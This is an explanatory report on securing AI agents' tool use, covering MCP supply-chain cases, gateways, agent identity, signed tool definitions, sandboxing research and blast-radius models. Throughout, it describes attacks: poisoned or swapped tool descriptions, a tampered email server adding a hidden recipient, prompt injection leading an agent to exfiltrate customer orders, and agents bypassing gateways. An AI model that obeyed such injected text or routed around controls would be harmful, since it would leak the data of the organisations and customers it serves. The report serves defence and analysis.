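For the supplier check, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency, advises choosing supported projects, because many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. It also advises auditing new servers under an organisation's strictest review. The sheet doesn't report how many bad tools these checks stop. The case reports offer some support in hindsight, since looking up the publisher would have exposed the impostors behind `postmark-mcp` and the skills.sh attack.

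Researchers have measured parts of the fourth and sixth steps. They have measured the error rates of scanners and description filters on test collections, but those studies didn't include a comparable measurement for an experienced person reading the same files. The evidence for testing in isolation is stronger. In the experiment on 140 skills, adding sandbox records to a skill's text exposed more of the malicious skills and reduced false alarms. Nobody has repeated that experiment with MCP servers, whose behaviour may depend on a remote service that a sandbox can't contain.

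A test also has to include attacks. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a list of seven questions for security staff, asks whether they have tried prompt injection on their own agent. For `send_email`, a tester could plant an instruction in a customer's message and then check the mail service's log for unexpected recipients.

The later steps address a weakness that the NSA describes in approval systems. A server that users have already connected can often gain new abilities or reach new data without new approval, and the users may not find out. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of tools with their versions and logging every call with its exact arguments and the identities involved. These recommendations also rest on expert judgement.

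### Lists that control what agents can call

Many organisations could complete the first six steps and still have agents calling unreviewed tools. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing division, explains that if the list of approved tools is only a document, nothing stops an agent from finding and using others. AWS recommends a documented security review before any tool becomes available, and a list entry with a pinned version, a data classification and an expiry date. The gateway or the agent's software must then enforce the list.

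With a gateway in place, a request to send an email goes through several checks before it reaches the server:

1. The gateway establishes which agent is calling and for whom.
2. It looks for `send_email` on that agent's list. Under a default-deny rule, it refuses any tool that isn't there.
3. It compares the arguments with the rules, in this case that the recipient must match the address on the order.
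4. It counts the agent's recent messages and refuses the fifty-first in an hour.
5. It forwards the call and records the decision.

Ordinary code makes these decisions outside the model, so a poisoned description that persuades the model doesn't change the rules. AWS warns against treating the limit on calls as only a way to save money, because an agent caught in a loop can affect other systems before anyone steps in. With the limit in the example, an agent could send at most 100 wrong emails if a fault went unnoticed for two hours.

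AWS describes five levels of maturity. At the second, tools are on a shared list that reviewers have to enforce themselves. At the third, traffic goes through a gateway, and at the fourth, the gateway applies default-deny rules to every call. The fifth includes automatic removal of expired tools. AWS names its own products in the third and fourth levels, but the method doesn't depend on them.

The gateway works only if the agent has no other route. An agent that can run terminal commands might start its own server or contact the mail service directly. The NSA therefore recommends a filtering proxy for outgoing connections and regular scans of the organisation's network for unapproved MCP servers. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint document on incident practices that also calls for network allowlists behind a monitored gateway, according to National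 Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

A gateway also can't inspect what the server does after receiving a call. The altered `postmark-mcp` added its hidden recipient at that point, so a gateway rule about recipients would have allowed every request. The monitoring step in the example therefore compares the agent's requests with the mail service's log.

AWS gives no measurements of how much harm gateways prevent. An organisation can test whether its own gateway enforces its list of allowed tools by having the agent call a tool that isn't on it. The NSA is cautious about programs that inspect MCP traffic for hidden instructions, and considers these programs immature. Such inspection is harder than checking a tool's name against a list, because the program has to judge what a piece of text is meant to make the model do.

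### Identities and credentials

The gateway's first check works only if the gateway can tell which agent is calling. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* described how often it can't. People share their own passwords with agents, so a service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. Developers give agents long-lived keys, which work for anyone who obtains a copy and are often left unprotected in settings files and logs.

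NIST followed this on 27 October with ten tenets, published in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three co-authors (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Under these tenets, each agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should get involved when the stakes rise. The rules on what the agent may do should be separate from its own decisions about what to try. Its actions should go into a record that it can't alter and that reveals tampering.

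The tenets are meant to work together. One problem they address is the "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. A customer might persuade the furniture supplier's agent to email them another customer's order. Giving the agent an identity wouldn't prevent this, because the agent really does send the message. To address this, NIST combines limited access, delegation, separate policy, and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

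In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests that an agent should act under its own identity. When it does a job for the business, such as sending the delivery emails, it should have permissions for that job. When it does a task for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both are allowed to do. If a sales employee asked the same agent to write to one of her clients, the request would carry both identities, and the log would show both names.

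Thakker distinguishes how long a credential lasts from whether the agent ever holds it. A token that expires after an hour limits how long a stolen copy works. A proxy that adds the credential as the call goes out keeps it away from the agent. Neither stops a hijacked agent from misusing the access it has, and a proxy that adds credentials to every request becomes a confused deputy itself, meaning it can be tricked into misusing its own authority. The proxy therefore needs a list of permitted destinations and separate permissions for each agent. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, their calls look identical in the mail service's log.

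Evidence for these measures comes from experience with ordinary software. NIST says that stolen long-lived tokens have caused many serious security incidents, but it doesn't estimate how many agent incidents the tenets would prevent. It drew up the tenets after more than 600 responses to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, so they reflect a wide range of expert opinion. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes Ryan Galluzzo, one of the co-authors, as saying that standards are normally much more mature before NIST starts such work.

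A company can start with the controls that already exist. On AWS's scale for agent credentials, the lowest level is a shared key with broad permissions. At the next level, each agent has its own role, and its activity is logged separately from that of people.

### When to ask a person

Google recommends getting the user's final approval before an agent takes an irreversible action with serious consequences. This is awkward for email because sent messages can't be reliably recalled. If an agent sent 50 messages an hour, an employee would have to approve one every 72 seconds.

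NIST, too, warns that frequent requests teach people to approve by habit. It compares this to an attack in which criminals flood someone with login prompts until the person accepts one. Officials disagree about how much approval is practical. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection told a conference in October 2026 that a human must always be involved. At the same conference, Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies have the staff for this at every step. He prefers restricted privileges with continuous monitoring.

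The furniture supplier could let routine updates go out under the recipient rule and hold only unusual ones, such as those with attachments, for an employee to approve. This would keep the requests few enough for the employee to read each one. Neither the officials nor the guidance cites a measurement of how many approvals a person can handle before they start approving requests without checking them.

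### Signed tool definitions

Re-approval depends on noticing that a tool has changed. Two proposals, ETDI (2025) and Secure Tool Manifest (2026), would attach digital signatures to tool definitions so that changes can be detected.

To sign a tool definition, the supplier uses a private key to calculate a signature from the definition's exact text, including the tool's name, description and input schema. The agent's software, or the gateway, checks the signature with the supplier's public key before the model reads the text. The check fails if even one character has changed since the supplier signed it. The software has to know in advance which public key belongs to the supplier, or an impostor could provide their own.

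A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the text and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the text is true or that the tool behaves well. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed the tool's definition in every version, including the altered one.

A signature alone doesn't stop a supplier from changing a tool's description after installation. In an example from the NSA's sheet, researchers built a malicious server that gave a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The server's operator could have signed both descriptions. To stop the swap, the agent's software has to compare the new description with the approved one, for which a saved hash is enough, and refuse the new one until someone has reviewed the change. The signature adds evidence of who made the change, and it stops an intruder who has taken over the supplier's hosting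 account but doesn't have the signing key.

The NSA instead recommends signing the messages that pass between agent and server. If each signed message includes an expiry time, an attacker can't capture a request to send an email and resubmit it the next day. The NSA bases part of this advice on OWASP's guidance for login sessions. Signing messages doesn't protect against a malicious server, which can sign its own messages correctly.

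The mathematics behind signatures is well tested, but their benefit for agents' tools is still a matter of judgement. Signatures on tool definitions help most against an outsider who alters an honest supplier's description, an attack that none of the five cases in the previous section involved.

### Haven: checking what a tool's code can do

An authentic definition may still misdescribe the tool. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool that is supposed to write text to a file. It does so, but it also sends a usage report containing the size of the text to an outside service. The developer may have meant no harm, yet a company with secret program code might not accept it. The researchers, from Brown University, designed a system to limit what such a tool can do. The paper doesn't name it, so "Haven" is only a label for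 it here. The system works in four steps:

1. A program analyses the tool's code without running it and lists every kind of effect the code could have, such as writing files or sending data over the network. The researchers call this list a synopsis.
2. The tool's developer puts each of these operations inside a small sandbox. A second analysis checks that no operation lacks one and that the tool can't alter the sandbox's settings.
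3. Before each call, software on the user's side compares the synopsis with a policy for the current task. It refuses the call if the tool has an unprotected effect that the policy forbids.
4. If the call goes ahead, the software sends settings for that call, and the sandboxes block anything outside them.

The analysis isn't enough on its own because it has to allow for every possible input. It can find that a tool writes files but not which file it will write, so it would have to reject any tool that might write outside the project folder. The sandbox can check the actual file path when the call arrives.

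The researchers tested a prototype on a real MCP server for programmers. They recorded sessions with two small Claude models in three scenarios, each with an intended version and one with an unwanted effect. They then replayed the recordings under four kinds of protection, so that changes in the models' behaviour couldn't affect the comparison.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed (of 3) | Unwanted versions blocked (of 3) |
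|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Haven | 3 | 3 |

Anthropic's fixed sandbox blocked a change the user had requested to a settings file, because such changes are usually suspicious, but let the hidden usage report through. Haven's policy could differ from one call to the next, so it allowed the change and blocked the report.

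The system's designers measured this benefit on only six cases, which they chose themselves. They also supplied the correct policy each time, whereas in practice someone would have to write it or trust a language model to do so. Tool developers have to modify their code to use Haven, and the prototype handles only the programming language Rust. Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals with Python and JavaScript, the languages used for many MCP servers. For remote servers, a full version would also need special hardware to prove that the server is running the code that the program analysed.

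Haven would probably have missed the change to `postmark-mcp`. The prototype limits network access by domain name, and the hidden copy went out through the mail service, which an email tool must be allowed to contact. Haven is better suited to catching the undisclosed usage report, which goes somewhere the task doesn't require.

### Tools that are safe alone and unsafe together

One of the three scenarios involved no attacker and no faulty tool. A user asked the agent to copy a settings file from another project and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contained a secret key, which became public when the publishing tool uploaded it. Adam and colleagues saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

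An attacker can exploit an agent that combines the three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. The furniture supplier's agent would have all three if it could look up orders, read customers' emails and call `send_email`. A criminal could email the company an instruction to look up recent orders and send them to an outside address. If the model followed the instruction, it would make two calls that it is normally allowed to make, using tools that had each passed review.

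The NSA's sheet describes two demonstrations of this kind. In the first, GitHub's MCP server could receive access to all of a user's projects at once, which allowed a malicious or compromised tool to copy text from a private project into a public one. In the second, the server that changed its description after installation had no access to the user's WhatsApp messages, but its malicious description led the agent to expose them through a trusted WhatsApp server that the agent also had.

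Removing any one of the three parts stops the attack. The recipient rule for `send_email`, which lets the agent write only to the address on an order, is not enough to do this. A criminal can place an order too, and the agent could then send other customers' details to the address on that order. Reviewing `send_email` alone would not have revealed this gap. To close it, the company would also have to restrict order lookups to the customer whose message the agent is answering.

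Checking combinations one at a time soon becomes impractical, since 20 tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Labeling each tool with the parts it supplies is easier, and software can then report any agent that holds all three. The NSA recommends something similar, grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data and keeping those that handle sensitive records apart from public tools. A policy can also change during a session. In Haven, for example, sensitive data in the conversation can switch off network access for later calls.

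The demonstrations show that dangerous combinations exist, but the NSA reports no test of how many attacks its grouping would stop. Haven's publishing scenario is a single measured success, and it depended on the policy software having information that the file contained a key.

### Who must secure local connections

Some weaknesses are in code that neither the tool's supplier nor the organisation wrote. In April 2026, OX Security argued that Anthropic's original MCP code contained one such weakness and that Anthropic should fix it there. Anthropic answered that the code worked as intended.

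To start a local server, an agent's software runs a command from its settings and then exchanges messages with the program that the command starts. In MCP, this kind of connection is called STDIO (standard input and output). OX first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an application that let users enter the command, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. The application's server ran any command a user entered. If the command didn't start a working MCP server, the user received an error message, but only after the command had run.

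OX says it ran commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers, and that its reports led to ten published vulnerabilities rated critical or high. These results are good evidence of a real danger. The figure of 200,000 servers at risk is an estimate, not a count of servers that OX broke into.

Anthropic did not consider this a valid vulnerability, because a user must explicitly approve the change to the settings file. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO connections and stressed that developers are responsible for securing their own code. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers, many without security training, can't each be expected to find and fix a danger in official code they trust.

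Anthropic's argument is convincing for someone who edits the settings on their own laptop, since that person could run the same command without MCP. It is much weaker for GPT Researcher, where a stranger could supply the command and somebody else owned the server, so the user's permission did not protect the owner. The application's developers made the immediate mistake of passing strangers' input to a function that starts programs, but a safer default in the official code could have protected them and many others. Such a default might refuse any command outside a short list. This would break some existing installations, and the protection would be incomplete because common launch programs can themselves download and run other code.

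The published guidance doesn't settle the question. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that, according to the MCP specification, the protocol can't itself enforce user consent or tool safety. That leaves the work to developers. The NSA asks developers to code carefully but also calls for clearer specifications, so its advice partly supports each side. Nobody in the dispute has measured how many vulnerable applications a change to the official code would fix.

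An organisation can protect itself without waiting for an answer. At the furniture supplier, an administrator would add the command that starts the email server to the approved list, which neither the agent nor its users could edit. The server would run in a sandbox with access only to the mail service, so a mistake in the command could do less damage.

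## Models that estimate how far an action can spread

Sandboxes and narrow permissions limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, and several recent models try to estimate how much damage remains possible. Researchers define "blast radius" in different ways, so a figure for it is hard to interpret without the definition. Some mean the set of systems an agent can reach, and others mean the expected disruption to everything that depends on those systems. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines it as a distance between two actions, based on the sensitivity of the resources involved and how far apart those resources are in a company's hierarchy. By this measure, the distance between reading a customer record and deleting it is zero, because both actions involve the same record.

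### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security staff, defines three measures:

- The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible once security controls are in force.
- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

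The guide's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders, so its reachable surface is broad. If an employee must approve every message, the agent can't send one by itself, and its maximum completed effect might be only reading records and writing drafts. But the agent has still read the records, and the approval covers only messages. If the agent can also open web pages, for example, it could put a customer's details into a web address, and the site's owner would receive them without an employee approving anything. The maximum completed effect would then be a disclosure. For this reason, OpenAI recommends limiting both what such an agent can read and where it can send data.

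The maximum completed effect can include changes in systems the agent has no access to. In the furniture supplier's case, it includes the invoice and the delivery partner's copy of the wrong address, because both follow without anyone making another decision.

OpenAI also advises judging an incident's severity by the effective blast radius and the completed effect, including what remains active and whether other agents are exposed. It gives no scale for these judgments, so two reviewers could rate the same agent differently. It also reports no test of whether the ratings predict damage.

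The three measures also don't include a method for finding the systems that react to a change. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents act under risk, separates the number of things an action touches directly from how much else depends on them. Changing an address updates one record, but billing and delivery both rely on that record. Estimating how much else depends on the things an action touches requires a map of the dependencies.

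### Adding up the affected services

Large web applications often consist of dozens of small services that call one another. When one of them fails, a language model can propose a repair, such as a restart, but the repair may disrupt services that were still working. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe GuardedAct, a system that estimates this side damage before it lets a repair go ahead. It uses a dependency graph, which is a map of the services and the connections between them, and calculates the blast radius of an action *a* as

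B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers every service *s* within three steps of the one the action targets. The weight w(s) is the service's request rate on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the estimated probability that the action will degrade the service.

GuardedAct gets this probability from a replay:

1. It builds a replica of the application, with a simple stand-in for each service that replays the last five minutes of recorded measurements.
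2. It applies the proposed repair to one stand-in and passes the effects along the graph for 60 simulated seconds.
3. It treats a service as degraded whenever its error rate is more than five percentage points above the level before the action, or its slowest responses (the 99th percentile) take over 50% longer.
4. It divides the time a service spent degraded by the 60 seconds.

A service that was degraded for 24 seconds gets a value of 0.4, and so does a service that is certain to fail for 24 seconds, so the value is a share of time. The weights have a similar weakness, because a payroll service that receives few requests gets a low weight even if its failure would be serious.

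GuardedAct then combines the blast radius, B, with a score, r, for how easily someone can reverse the action. This score is 0.90 for undoing a configuration change and 0.10 for a restart. The repair runs automatically if 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r) is at least 0.6, and otherwise goes to a person. B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident, so a worse alternative can make a repair run automatically without making it any safer. For example, a restart with a blast radius of 0.44 scores 0.46 and goes to a person if B_max is 0.74, but it scores 0.74 and runs automatically if B_max is 1.5.

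Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network running in 30 containers. They introduced five kinds of fault, such as a memory leak and a wrong setting, and repeated each 100 times. They compared GuardedAct with a language model that carried out its own repairs immediately, the same model restricted to five types of repair but without the simulation, and a fixed rulebook.

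| Method | Application recovered | Healthy services damaged | Average recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acting directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed rulebook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Restricted list of repairs | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

Side damage was 20.4 percentage points lower with GuardedAct than with the model acting directly. The restricted list alone, which needs no estimate of blast radius, accounts for 11.4 of those points. The other nine came from the simulation and the approval rule together, and people helped with GuardedAct but not with the other methods. Cai and colleagues don't explain who these people were or how they decided. When they removed the blast-radius estimate, recovery fell for all five faults, which is some evidence that the estimate helps. They don't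 report how closely predicted damage matched actual damage, and they had no runs without repair to show which services the original fault would have reached anyway.

The main test, with the threshold at 0.6, damaged 5.2% of healthy services, but in a separate analysis the "harm rate" stayed below 4% at every threshold between 0.55 and 0.70. The paper doesn't define the harm rate, so the two figures may measure different things.

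The limit of three steps comes from a pilot study in which effects beyond that distance made up less than 2% of all observed degradation. That is a reasonable basis for this application and this kind of damage, but a poor one for errors in data. A delay can fade as it passes from service to service, whereas a wrong address stays wrong each time it is copied. GuardedAct's formula would give the supplier's address error a blast radius of zero, because the billing program and the mail system both worked at normal speed and reported no errors. To use the formula for such cases, an organisation would have to define "affected" differently, for instance as ending up with a wrong record.

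### One missing connection

Suppose the supplier runs tests with wrong addresses, records how often each system ends up with an error, and weights each system by importance. (All the figures are invented.) Its map shows three systems that use the customer record but omits the delivery partner.

| System | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Mail | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
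| Order tracking | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Total on the map | | | 0.44 |
| Delivery partner, not on the map | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Actual total | | | 0.74 |

Omitting the connection to the partner leaves out 41% of the blast radius. A wrong probability would usually distort the estimate less. If the true figure for billing were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the total would rise only to 0.54. Billing would have to be certain to go wrong to match the effect of the missing partner. An error in the figure for order tracking could add at most 0.02. Omitting a connection also leaves out everything reached through it, such as the drivers who receive the partner's addresses. A reviewer can question the 0.4 in the table, but no row would prompt them to ask about the partner.

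Weights and probabilities are never negative, so adding a system to the map can't lower the total. If the other figures are right, the total from an incomplete map is therefore a minimum. A high total is a good reason to stop an action, but a low total is a weak reason to allow it because the missing systems could raise the total.

The total is also an average, so it is the same whether or not the systems tend to fail together. A value of 0.44 could come from frequent small errors or from a 44% chance that all three mapped systems go wrong at once, and a company might prepare for these two situations very differently.

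### How complete the maps are

Studies of ordinary software suggest that missing connections are common. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) repeatedly mapped one demonstration application using its traces, which are records of requests as they pass between services. The maps had between 22 and 30 connections, with a median of 23. A typical map therefore lacked at least seven of the connections in the fullest one, which may itself have been incomplete.

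*Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its method watches the operating system's network activity, and in three minutes it recovered the known map of a test application with 20 services and 32 connections. The researchers had written the application themselves and sent traffic through every service at a steady rate. They note that they have no evidence about connections that software uses rarely or only under special conditions. For example, three minutes of observation in the afternoon would miss a connection used only for an overnight copy to a partner.

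Real applications also change. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) analysed records from Alibaba and found that a dependency graph contained, on average, more than 45 different patterns of calls, and that the mix of these patterns shifted over time. Such records often have many gaps, and *Complexity at Scale* (2025), another analysis of Alibaba's services, warns that two patterns may look different only because data are missing.

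Loops cause a separate difficulty. *Recursive Governance* (2026) maps agents that use each other's output, and applies a preset penalty to an agent's risk score when an agent it depends on has failed a test. The order of calculation is well defined only if the map contains no loops, and the supplier's business has one. A customer who gets a wrong invoice writes to complain, and the agent that reads the complaint may change the record again. GuardedAct's formula can handle a loop because it counts each service once, but this means it gives no extra weight to the second round of errors.

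### Probability, severity and reach

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula from banking. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the share of the money it would lose, times the amount at risk. The two researchers, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, estimate an agent's expected harm in the same way:

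expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Blast radius here means the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars the action can reach. Severity is the size of the harm, reduced by the chance that someone detects it in time and can repair it.

If each step has the same chance *h* of being harmful, the agent gets through T steps safely with probability (1 − h)^T, so the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an ordinary session has 12 steps and a 0.4% chance of financial harm at each, which gives a 4.7% chance of financial harm per session. Suppose that a wrong address costs the supplier $40 per order, that staff notice half of such errors in time, and that they can repair 80% of those they notice. The severity is then $24 per order. If the agent can reach ten open orders, the expected harm is 0.047 × $24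 × 10, or about $11 per session.

Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of steps always less than doubles this probability, although they claim that for small *h* the increase is more than proportional. If P is the probability for T steps, the probability for 2T steps is P × (2 − P). Going from 12 steps to 24 raises the probability from 4.7% to 9.2%, a factor of 1.95. With the 18% chance per step that they use for an agent under attack, it rises only from 90.8% to 99.1%, because a harmful action was already very likely within 12 steps.

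Longer tasks could become dangerous faster than the formula predicts if an early mistake makes later ones more likely or the agent collects more permissions as it works. In either case, *h* would change from step to step, and the formula would no longer apply. The probability of any harm is also different from the expected number of harmful actions, which is *h* × *T* and exactly doubles when *T* doubles.

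Multiplying three averages can badly understate the harm because the factors tend to rise together. An attacker who takes over an agent makes harmful actions more likely, suppresses the logs that would reveal them, and gains access to more systems. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions, 3% of them under attack. The average financial loss was $1,775 per session, while multiplying the averages gave $838. Attacked sessions made up 98% of the worst 1%. The researchers chose these parameters for illustration, so the 2.1-fold difference isn't a measurement of real agents, but multiplying the averages would still give too low an estimate wherever the factors rise together.

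The same problem arises across a group of agents, because a blast radius calculated for one agent leaves out weaknesses that many agents share. In the simulation, a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover its repairable losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. With 256 independent agents, the reserve fell to $153 per agent, because bad sessions at some agents coincided with good ones at others. When all 256 ran on one shared model, the reserve was $782 per agent, because a weakness in the model affected many of them at once.

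Multiplying scores can also make a grave action look minor if its reach is small. Emailing one patient's file to a stranger affects a single record, but nobody can recall the email. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, avoid this problem by rating an action by the highest of three scores: the confidentiality of the data, the difficulty of reversing the action, and how far its effects could spread. They leave out likelihood. The email would get a high rating under this rule, but so would every delivery update the supplier sends, because nobody can recall those either. The rule is better for deciding what to forbid or hold for approval than for estimating how much damage to expect.

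### A limit on delegated authority

An agent may pass parts of its task to sub-agents, which may delegate further. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes rules that prevent a sub-agent from reaching anything the agent above it can't reach. The rules don't require an estimate of how likely a mistake is.

An administrator scores each resource from 0 to 1 based on the number of people and systems affected (40%), the difficulty of undoing a change (40%) and the sensitivity of the data (20%). In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared document 0.40, a customer record 0.72 and an outgoing email 0.78. Each agent has a budget and may use a resource only if its permissions include that resource and the resource's score is no higher than the agent's remaining budget.

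Suppose an agent starts with a budget of 1.0 and uses 0.40 of it to edit a shared document. It has 0.60 left, so it can no longer open a customer record. When it delegates to a sub-agent, the budget ceiling shrinks by default to 70% of its previous value, and the 0.40 already used still counts against it. The sub-agent therefore has 0.70 minus 0.40, or 0.30, left, which is enough to change calendar entries but not documents.

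A sub-agent's permissions are a subset of those above it, and its remaining budget can't be larger. Any resource that passes both tests for the sub-agent therefore passes them for the agent that delegated to it. This proves that reach never grows from one agent to the next, though it can stay the same.

The guarantee requires that permissions only ever narrow, that sub-agents inherit spent budgets, and that all agents use the same scores. If the sub-agent in the example started with nothing spent, it would have 0.70 available and its parent only 0.60, so it could use a resource with a score of 0.65 that its parent couldn't. Every call also has to pass through a gateway that the attacker hasn't compromised. The records start afresh with each session, and in Muruaga's own tests, an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another got through.

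He tested his program on 99 invented cases with chains of two to eight delegations, and all gave the expected result. These results support the claim that the program follows the rules, but there are no data from agents in daily use. He also has not checked whether resources with higher scores cause more harm when something goes wrong.

The guarantee covers only what agents can reach through their own calls, not reactions such as the billing program's invoice. The score for a customer record counts the systems affected, so it can account for these reactions, but only if the administrator knows about them.

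### Chains that nobody sees whole

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, doubt that anyone can foresee cascading effects by examining components one at a time. In their example, an employee writes to a company's mental-health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The passing complaint then leads to a formal report to the company, even though each component may have worked as intended.

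Neumann and Singh argue that testing each component alone can miss what the components do together, because they can strengthen, weaken or cancel one another's effects. They add that each organisation typically sees only the components it manages, and usually nobody sees them all. Agents make this worse, they argue, by choosing tools while they work, so the chain doesn't exist until the agent has built it. They give constructed examples and no measurements, so they can't establish how often harm arises this way. Their argument is about audits of AI models, but it applies equally to estimates of blast radius.

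The objection applies most strongly to calculations that need a complete map of connections in advance, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge their estimate does. An agent that finds and uses a new service in the middle of a task adds a connection that no earlier simulation could include. The argument about interacting components applies less to GuardedAct, because its replay passes effects through several services together and can capture some interactions if the stand-ins behave realistically. GuardedAct also chooses from five known repairs within an application whose operator may own every service, so the objection matters little there. It matters much more if the same sum is used for an agent that deals with customers and partners.

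The product of probability, severity and reach has little value as a forecast. Its formula for probability treats steps as independent and equally risky, but in a cascade one step changes the risk of the next. The user must also supply the blast radius, which still requires a map of what the action can reach. The product remains useful as a list of what to estimate. Nagaraj and Lee themselves reject the idea that the factors are independent.

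Muruaga's guarantee still holds for direct effects, because the gateway refuses any tool outside the agent's permissions, however the agent found it. This doesn't require predicting which path the agent will take. His system also blocks forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside, but this protection is less robust because it relies on a complete list of those combinations. With the full list, none of 544 attempts at data theft succeeded. When he removed one pair, 39.9% succeeded.

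OpenAI's reachable surface is also still useful for describing an agent's own permissions, because an organisation can look those up. The maximum completed effect is harder to establish, since it may include reactions in systems that belong to someone else. But an organisation can limit that effect without knowing every reaction. If the supplier holds every address change until an employee approves it, neither the billing program nor the partner's system reacts before then, even if nobody has mapped them. If the employee approves a wrong address by mistake, however, it can still spread to unmapped systems.

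## Trials that record what agents change outside their task

The models above predict how far an action's effects could spread. An organisation can also let the agent work in a test copy of its systems and look for changes that the task didn't require.

### Counting side effects

A trial of this kind has four steps:

1. Save the state of everything the trial covers, such as files, database records and mailboxes.
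2. Give the agent its task and let it finish.
3. Save the state again and list the differences.
4. Remove the changes that the task required and compare the rest with a baseline.

Suppose the furniture supplier asks its agent to change one customer's address. The supplier starts two identical copies of its systems at 9:00, with the agent working in one and idle in the other, and saves both at 9:10.

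| Record | 9:00 | 9:10, agent idle | 9:10, agent worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's address | Old | Old | New |
| Customer's invoices | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chairs in stock | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Price of a table | $400 | $380 | $380 |
| Customer's waiting order | Not released | Released | Not released |

The task required the new address, so that change doesn't count as a side effect. A comparison with the starting state shows three side effects: the invoice, the stock and the price. But web orders and a scheduled discount also changed the stock and the price in the copy where the agent was idle.

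Comparison with the idle copy shows two side effects, the invoice and the waiting order. A program releases waiting orders to the warehouse at 9:05, but it skipped this one because the agent had it open for editing. Comparison with the starting state would miss this, because the order looked the same at 9:00 and at 9:10.

A third possible baseline is a run in which a careful employee changes only the address. The billing program would issue a second invoice in that run too, so only the order would count as a difference. A company that wants to know everything that follows from automating address changes needs the idle copy as its baseline. The careful employee's run would be better for comparing two agents' mistakes.

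All of this assumes that the copies would behave alike without the agent. If web orders arrive at random, the supplier should first compare several idle copies to see how much they differ on their own.

### Relative reachability

Researchers first worked out the problem of baselines for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. If an agent earns its reward only for crossing a room quickly, it has no reason to walk around a vase. Its designers could list every object it must not break, but the list would never be complete. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty instead:

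total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalized. The penalty can be larger than the benefit of saving a few seconds by breaking a vase but smaller than the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states:

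d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states *s*. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to *s*, from 1 if it is already there to 0 if it can't get there. For example, suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and the length of the routes is ignored. If the agent pushes a box into a corner and can then reach only six states, d is 0.4. If it pushes the box sideways and loses access to one state, d is 0.1. An earlier measure, based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, gave both pushes the maximum penalty.

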